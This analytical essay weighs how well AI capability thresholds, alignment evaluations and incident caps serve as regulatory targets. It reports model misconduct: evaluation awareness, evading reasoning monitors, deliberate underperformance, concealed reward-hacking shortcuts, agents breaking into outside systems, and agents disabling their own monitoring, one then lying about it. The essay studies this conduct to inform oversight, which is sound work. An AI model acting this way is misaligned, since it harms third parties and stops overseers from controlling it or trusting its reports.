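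The estimate of time saved had nearly doubled while the feasibility scores stayed low, so whether Mythos 5.2 crossed CB-2 depends on which measure matters more. Mowshowitz agrees that it probably didn't, but he asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. His first point is hard to answer, because if the company doesn't name a result that would count as a crossing, nobody else can show that one has happened.

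A number might not help much if experts had to guess at it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on trials with people. Such trials are slow and small, and the company released three versions of Mythos between June and November. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone making a weapon. It would be easier for outsiders to check whether a model removes a particular obstacle than whether it can replace an expert.

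Anthropic still took precautions after the November result. It sold the model as Claude Fable 5.2 with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and offered the less restricted Mythos version to vetted organisations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company was already applying safeguards before it believed a model had reached CB-2, which is sensible when the measurement is this poor.

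Companies hear much more about safeguards that are too strict than about ones that are too loose. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, because the model was refusing too many legitimate ones. Anthropic kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Biologists complain when a legitimate question is refused, but a terrorist who gets a useful answer does not report it. A company that corrects the errors it hears about will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards, even if it is conscientious.

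Even a fairly clear estimate can leave room for dispute over whether a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz reports that METR thought AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. That threshold had earlier referred to a doubling of the pace of progress. Faster research doesn't always mean equally faster progress, and even if it did, METR's estimate ranged from just below a doubling to a tripling, so it could hardly settle the dispute.

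### Limits that the companies changed

In August 2026 Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). It had made a bigger change in February, when version 3.0 of its scaling policy dropped cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had listed them as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards to be settled later. Anterola and colleagues observe that the company never settled either. It continued to test its models' hacking skills without promising to act on the results.

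Two months later, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. This was probably the most drastic restriction any leading company had placed on a finished model, and no threshold required it. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as saying that the decision did not stem from its scaling policy. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public model of the same class with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

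Anthropic's judgement arguably protected the public better than a badly drafted threshold would have, but no rule required the restriction, so the company could lift it whenever it liked. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, critics could have called the release reckless, but they couldn't have shown that it broke the company's own cyber limit, because the company no longer had one.

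### Two decisions to wait

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

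This is the clearest case of a proxy target working as intended. OpenAI held back a model that did not meet its standard, even though doing so put the company at some disadvantage. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and graded the results itself.

Anthropic delayed its next model earlier in development, putting off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

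Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue during the delay. The estimate covers only timing, not any benefit from a safer model. It suggests that one company has little control over when dangerous AI arrives, and a regulator that held one company to a strict limit would have the same problem.

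### Whether the tests track harm

For biology, the best evidence on whether test scores track harm is a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

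AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About 5.2 per cent of those with AI did so (four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it (five people). A regulator that relied on the written virology test, which o3 had already passed, would have expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably not have detected it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI could have made success less likely or much more likely. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025, so the result can't be generalized to trained biologists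 or to the models of late 2026.

Cyber tests probably track harm more closely than biology tests do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that an AI model can find a flaw, write the attack and carry it out entirely within computer systems, while a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Success in Zero Energy is therefore much closer to a real break-in than a good answer about virology is to an epidemic. The damage still depends on who can use the model and how well the victims defend themselves.

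A threshold that makes OpenAI add safeguards may protect the public for less than a year before a similar model appears without them. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. AISI has since found a narrower gap, though it warns that downloadable models may not match the latest jumps as quickly.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the notes it writes to itself before answering.

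GPT-6 Astra had already caused some concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. OpenAI also found that the model broke fewer rules than Sol in ordinary tests. But a model that can hide its abilities on instruction might also do so unprompted.

The problem mostly affects low scores, which may mean that the model can't do the task or that it isn't trying. A model can't fake a break-in to a network it lacks the skill to enter, so twelve successes in Zero Energy remain good evidence of ability whether or not the model recognised the test. A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold is therefore easier to trust than a finding that it hasn't.

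A model that recognises a test of good behaviour can pass by behaving well during the test. OpenAI built tests that gave a model a very hard hacking task and the opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to break in in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's training was meant to make it better behaved, which may explain the difference, but Astra may also be better at recognising the tests.

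Repeated testing can also let a flawed model through by chance. Suppose each flawed version of a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing an alignment test. If a company rejects each version that fails and tests another, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the first five flawed versions will pass. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily such a model, but outsiders learn less from a pass if they don't know how many versions failed first.

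*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a clear example of training that spoiled a measure. Google penalised a model during training for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good mark without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

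A regulator using the number of admitted shortcuts as a proxy target would have reported a great success. Goodhart's law applied within a single training run, even though nobody had intended to cheat. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A legislature would need the same care, because a legal limit on suspicious reasoning would give every company a reason to train the suspicious words away.

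### Incidents as precursors

Incidents outside tests avoid some of these difficulties because the model's mistakes have real effects. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. That year, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

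OpenAI used that incident much as nuclear regulators use a precursor. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and built the traps that Sol failed. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, once new security rules were in place. OpenAI learned from the incident, before anything much worse happened, that its test environment was leaking, which no forecast or risk model had shown.

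Other cases show why voluntary disclosure isn't enough. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

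California's SB 53 now requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The European code's deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These laws were written mainly to catch disasters and would miss many of their precursors. In California, a loss of control or a theft of the model itself counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met none of these conditions. The state will publish its first yearly summary in 2027 without company names, so outsiders won't be able to use it to compare companies.

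### What an incident-rate target would need

A legislature could go further and cap the number of incidents. This number would change often enough for people to learn from it, unlike the probability of a catastrophe. If a company is allowed 20 serious incidents a year and its true average is 20, it will have 28 or more by chance in only about one year in 20. A regulator could reasonably treat 35 as a failure without waiting for a disaster.

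The cap would need a denominator, because the significance of 19 incidents depends on how much work the agents did. Nineteen in 10 million tasks is about 1 in 500,000, while 19 in 10 billion is about 1 in 500 million. Aviation uses flight hours, which are hard to inflate, but AI companies decide for themselves what counts as a task. If a company with 20 incidents in 10 million tasks starts logging each task as four smaller ones, its rate falls from 2 per million to 0.5 per million. Hours of agent activity might be harder to manipulate, although a faster model does more work in an hour.

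The incident rate can also fall while the public becomes less safe. If companies halve the rate but their agents do ten times as much work, the number of incidents will rise fivefold. The legislature would probably also want to limit the total number of incidents, and someone would then have to divide that limit among the companies.

The target would also need severity grades. An agent that reads a file it shouldn't have opened inside its own company is far less serious than one that breaks into a hospital. Nobody has a risk model for grading misbehaving agents the way nuclear analysts grade accident precursors, so the grades would have to rest on things inspectors can establish, such as whether the agent reached outside systems, how long it ran before anyone noticed, and whether a safeguard or luck stopped it. These grades would be easier to apply, but they might give too little weight to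 a quiet deception that hurt nobody.

Reporting would have to be compulsory, and even then a cap on reported incidents could reward poor monitoring. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents in a year and monitors its agents so well that it finds and reports 18. Another has 100 but finds and reports only 10. The first company would exceed a limit of 12 and the second would meet it, although the second has five times as many incidents. The first could then comply by cutting back its monitoring.

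One remedy is to punish concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves. American aviation regulators go further and usually waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a program run by NASA. AI companies could get similar protection for incidents they report early, but it would be awkward to also fine them when their reports exceed a cap.

A regulator could also estimate how many incidents companies miss. Suppose inspectors search a sample of a company's logs and find 10 incidents, 6 of which the company had already reported. That suggests the company catches about 60 per cent, so if it reported 18 incidents, the true number is around 30. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for everyone to find. Inspectors would also need access to private logs, which may contain customers' data.

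A regulator could use audits like these to set a credible limit on ordinary agent failures. Counting those failures would be much less informative about the risk of an engineered pandemic, where a terrorist may need only a few harmless-looking answers, or about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.
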